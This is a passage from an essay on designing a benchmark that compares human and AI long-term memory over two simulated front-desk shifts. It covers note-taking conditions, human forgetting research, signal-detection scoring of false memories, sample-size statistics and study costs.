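| Order | Did it come before or after the fire alarm? | BEAM |
| Source | Did you see that it was damaged, or did someone tell you? | No clear example |
| Changed facts | Which room is Marta in now, and where was she on the first day? | LongMemEval |
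| Planned actions | None: the courier returns, and the participant should hand him a form | TriggerBench |
| Events that never happened | Did a parcel come for the finance team? | EMemBench |

A fair test should check whether a system remembers where it learned something, because a courier's guess about a parcel's contents deserves less trust than a message from the person who packed it. When a fact has changed, the test should ask for both the old and the current versions, because a system that overwrites its old notes would get only the current one right.

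Testers need a different method for planned actions, because a question would remind the participant to act. The participant gets the instruction on the first day and has to act on it during the half-hour of work on the third day. Testers count missed actions and actions taken at the wrong moment, such as handing the form to a different courier. Hardly anyone could remember 50 such errands, so each participant should get about five. Testers can pool the results across people, or across several runs of an AI system with different errands.

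### What "48 hours' worth of experiences" means for a machine

Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how much material the test should include. If an office worker reads and writes 30,000 tokens of text a day, two days come to 60,000 tokens, which an AI system could read in minutes. If a camera records two 16-hour days at one frame per second and 258 tokens per frame, the video comes to 29.7 million tokens, almost 500 times as much.

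If a test matched only elapsed time for people and machines, it would be too easy for the machines, because a file does not degrade while a computer is idle. Matching the number of tokens would also be unfair, because two systems can turn the same video into very different numbers of tokens, and people don't process video as tokens.

The number and similarity of events are a better basis for comparison, because people and machines can go through the same events. In this test, both would work the same two shifts at normal speed, and the AI system should follow the same three-day calendar as the people. Idle time costs little, and some products need it. ChatGPT, for example, reviews past chats in the background. Testers should still report the number of tokens. Four hours of video at the rate above come to about 3.7 million tokens, too many to reload into a million-token context window.

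Unlike the AI system, people also live two days of their own lives between the first shift and the questions. Nobody knows how much unrelated work would be equivalent for a machine. Testers could run the AI system once with a large amount of unrelated office work between shifts and once with none. If its score barely changed, the exact amount would not matter.

### Who may take notes

Letting an AI system take notes but not people would favour the AI. But people without notes are the standard Legg had in mind when he spoke of remembering a name the next day. The test therefore needs one group of people who can take notes and another who can't, along with two controls.

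| Condition | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Own notes | A notebook that they fill in during the shifts | Its usual memory features |
| No notes | Memory alone | External memory switched off |
| No experience | People who never worked the shifts | A new copy with an empty memory |
| Evidence supplied | The relevant message or clip, shown with the question | The same |

The test should mainly compare people who have notebooks with the AI system using its usual memory, since both can use what they wrote down. The people should know that they may take notes, as new employees usually do, but not that anyone will question them.

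Testing people and systems that didn't experience the shifts shows how many answers can be guessed. If a question asks where someone put the milk, "in the fridge" is a good guess for anyone. Epoch AI subtracts the result of a short run of its board game from that of a long run for a similar reason. Testers can also supply the evidence needed to answer a question, in which case a wrong answer suggests poor vision or reasoning rather than poor memory.

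Most AI products of 2026 should score the same without their notes as they would without the experience. A clear difference would mean either that the system had learned by changing its weights or that information had leaked.

### How much people remember

Human memory does not provide a single standard, because results depend heavily on the material and on how the experimenter asks.

| Material | Delay | Result |
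|---|---|---|
| Rows of 13 nonsense syllables, learned perfectly | 2 days | 23–37% of the learning time saved |
| The same | 31 days | 4–26% saved |
| A story with 25 details, heard once | None | About 15 details |
| The same | 1 day | 10–11.5 details |
| A real event | 2 days or more | At best about 25% of the experience |
| One-second clips of an hour's walk | 1 day | 56% or 63% right, with 50% by guessing |

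The syllable results come from an experiment that the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus ran on himself in 1879 and 1880. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated it with Dros as the only subject. He spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The table combines his results with those of Ebbinghaus and two people in an earlier replication.

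The measure is savings, the share of the original learning time that a person saves when relearning the list. If a list took 25 repetitions to learn at first and 20 the second time, the savings are 20%. Someone who recalls nothing may still relearn the list faster, so savings of 20% do not mean that the person could recall 20% of it.

Most of the forgetting happened early. Ebbinghaus's savings fell to 58% after 20 minutes and 44% after an hour, but then only to 28% after two days and 21% after a month. Holding the test at the front desk after three days instead of two would therefore make little difference, but holding it after 20 minutes would make it much easier. Murre and Dros also found that the curve probably jumps upwards at one day, which some researchers attribute to sleep. This is a reason to give people the full two days instead of fitting both shifts and the questions into an afternoon.

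The story results come from Logical Memory, a standard clinical test. Barman, Assmann and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic variation of the RASGRF1 regulatory region affects human hippocampus-dependent memory*, gave it to two large groups of young adults. The first group heard one story, recalled it immediately, and was unexpectedly asked to recall it again a day later. They lost roughly 30% of the details. The second group heard two stories and also recalled them after half an hour. Their average fell only from about 33 to 31 details out of 50 over a day.

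The extra recall probably explains much of this difference, although the groups may also have differed in other ways. *Accelerated forgetting in healthy older samples* (McGibbon, Jansari and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with epilepsy who seemed to remember normally for four weeks when researchers kept testing him on the same stories. When they used different stories at each delay, he was clearly impaired within a day and had lost everything within two weeks. A fair test should therefore ask about each event at only one delay and stop an AI system from saving its own answers.

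Memory for real events is closer to what the receptionist needs. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) staged events so that they could check people's accounts of them. According to Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*, 74 people took part, and those who went on a gallery tour described it two days later. Others recalled having a hospital mask fitted, some as long as two years later. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people recalled at best about a quarter of their experience. But 93% to 95% of the details they did recall were correct.

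Memory looks much worse when the experimenter chooses which details to test. Misra, Marconi and colleagues (2018), in *Minimal memory for details in real life events*, recorded people walking for about an hour outdoors or through a museum. The next day, each person watched one-second clips, half of them from someone else's walk along the same route. People who had walked outdoors recognised their own walk only slightly more often than chance, and those who had walked through the museum did somewhat better.

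These two studies are compatible because Diamond's participants could leave out whatever they had forgotten, while Misra's had to judge moments they may never have noticed. A fair test should therefore include both free descriptions and questions about details the examiner picks. The 93% to 95% figure is not a fixed standard for AI systems. Diamond explains in TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?* that the study had no easily confused events or leading questions. The front desk, by contrast, would have many similar parcels.

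Baycrest, a Canadian research centre, reports that younger adults tended to remember the order of events better than older adults in a related study. So a comparison group made up only of students would probably set the standard too high.

### AGI items that most adults would fail

Hendrycks and colleagues' word-list item has a pass mark of 90%. In both of Barman's groups, people recalled only about 10 of 15 words immediately after seeing them once, so the average person would fail even without the 48-hour delay. One group saw the list three times and recalled between 10 and 11 words a day later. The other group, which saw the list five times and recalled it several times in the first half hour, averaged nearly 14 words the next day, or just over 90%.

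A good memory technique can make this item much easier. In *Spatial contexts with reliable neural representations support reinstatement of subsequently placed objects*, 80% of participants recalled more than 90% of 23 objects that researchers had placed in the rooms of a virtual palace the participants had already learned. The AGI item includes no such technique, and without one, remembering for a week is also harder than remembering for two days. *Subjective Memory Ability and Long-Term Forgetting in Patients Referred for Neuropsychological Assessment* reports that after a week, healthy people had forgotten 43% of the words they remembered after half an hour.

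Other items test verbatim recall of a phone number, limerick, sentence or three-step mathematical proof. A random phone number has about as little meaning as a row of nonsense syllables, and even people who had learned such rows perfectly needed most of the original time to relearn them two days later. Most adults would probably fail to recall a number they had heard once without expecting to be asked about it. A limerick is easier because rhyme and rhythm help, but one wrong word would still make the answer inexact.

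Most people would also fail to copy a complex circuit diagram from memory. In *Incidental visual memory and metamemory for a famous monument*, only 19 of 119 people drew a well-known monument with the right number of openings, and five drew it perfectly. They had not studied the monument for a test, but someone asked about a diagram without warning would not have studied either.

People would do much better on the items about the gist of a story or film. Barman's participants forgot many exact details, but these items do not require them. Some versions of Logical Memory also score gist separately, giving credit for remembering that the story was about a woman even if her name is forgotten. An AI system could therefore be better than most people at remembering events and still lose all three points for verbatim memory. Conversely, because computers can store text exactly, a system with good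 notes might easily earn those points but be poor at recalling what happened. Scoring each item against people who took the same test would make both results easier to interpret.

### Scoring false memories

A system that answers "yes" to every question about whether something happened will never miss a real event. Testers therefore need two numbers: the hit rate, which is how often it says yes to real events, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it says yes to invented ones. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of how well the system tells real events from invented ones:

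d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| System B | 95% | 50% | 1.64 |
| People in Misra's museum study | 59% | 33% | 0.72 (average of individual scores) |

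System B remembers more real events, but System A is better at telling real events from invented ones. The percentage of correct answers could hide this. If 90% of the questions were about real events, B would get 90.5% right and A 81%. With equal numbers of real and invented events, A would lead by 85% to 72.5%. Each system's d′ score would be the same in both tests.

The formula can't be used when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions. With 50 questions and no false alarms, the false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/51, or about 1%. The measure also assumes that familiarity varies equally for real and invented events, which may not be true of an AI system. Asking for confidence on a five-point scale, as Barman and colleagues did with pictures, would help to check this assumption.

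Testers should publish the hit rate and false-alarm rate as well as d′, because the two rates can change separately. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, people recognised fewer of the tunes they had heard as time passed but did not make more false alarms. An AI system whose false alarms rose over time would have a different problem, even if its d′ fell by the same amount.

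Free descriptions need a different score because they have no fixed list of yes-or-no questions. Diamond and colleagues counted the details people recalled and separately measured the share that were correct. Testers should also distinguish a distorted detail, such as the wrong colour of jacket, from an invented one. In *The Difference between Right and Wrong*, people retelling stories invented details so rarely (0.01% of the time) that the researchers did not analyse them.

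### How many questions are enough

Even a good test gives only an estimate, because a different set of questions would produce a different score. If a system answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system answers 80% of 50 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Its true rate could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the error would take four times as many questions.

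The standard error is larger if several questions concern the same event, because a participant who missed the courier will probably get all the questions about the parcel wrong. If there are m questions on each event and their results have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With five questions on each of ten events and a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 5.7 points to 8.4, and the 50 questions give as much information as about 23 independent ones.

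Misra and colleagues found this kind of dependence in people. Someone who correctly judged one moment of the walk was more likely to be right about moments shortly before or after it, and the effect faded over roughly half a minute. The events at the front desk are more than two minutes apart on average, which should be enough to avoid this dependence if each question of the same kind concerns a different event.

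With 50 questions of each kind except planned actions, the test would have 300 questions. At half a minute each, they would take a person two and a half hours, so each person could answer a random selection of 120 in one hour. The group averages would still be fairly precise, but an individual's score on each kind, based on 20 questions, would have a standard error of about nine points. The test would therefore show whether an AI system beats the average person more reliably than it would show the system's exact percentile. Repeating the AI runs would reduce the effect of randomness in the system's answers, a problem Burnell and colleagues point out, but would not make up for having too few events.

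### The cost, and what nobody seems to have tried

With 100 people in each main group, the estimate of the share of people a system beats would have a standard error of up to five percentage points, not counting errors in individual scores. Each person would work two two-hour shifts, then another half hour, and answer questions for an hour.

| Group | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
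| Own notes | 100 | 5.5 | 550 |
| No notes | 100 | 5.5 | 550 |
| No experience, then with evidence supplied | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Total | 230 | | 1,190 |

This would cost $35,700 at the $30 an hour that Epoch AI paid its board game players. Epoch's study allowed 15 people up to 60 hours each, or 900 hours in total, so the cost is not unusual for this kind of research. Two of Epoch's 15 players dropped out early. At that rate, each group would need about 115 recruits to end with 100 people.

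Researchers have tried many parts of this test, including invented events, runs without experience, human comparison groups and delayed questions about streaming video. But nobody seems to have put people and AI systems through the same live events and then questioned both without warning two days later. Researchers also seem to have done little testing of AI systems with questions about source or about actions planned days ahead, and there are no human scores for the complete set of questions. Writing and filming the events would add to the $35,700, and each new script would need a new group of people to measure its difficulty.
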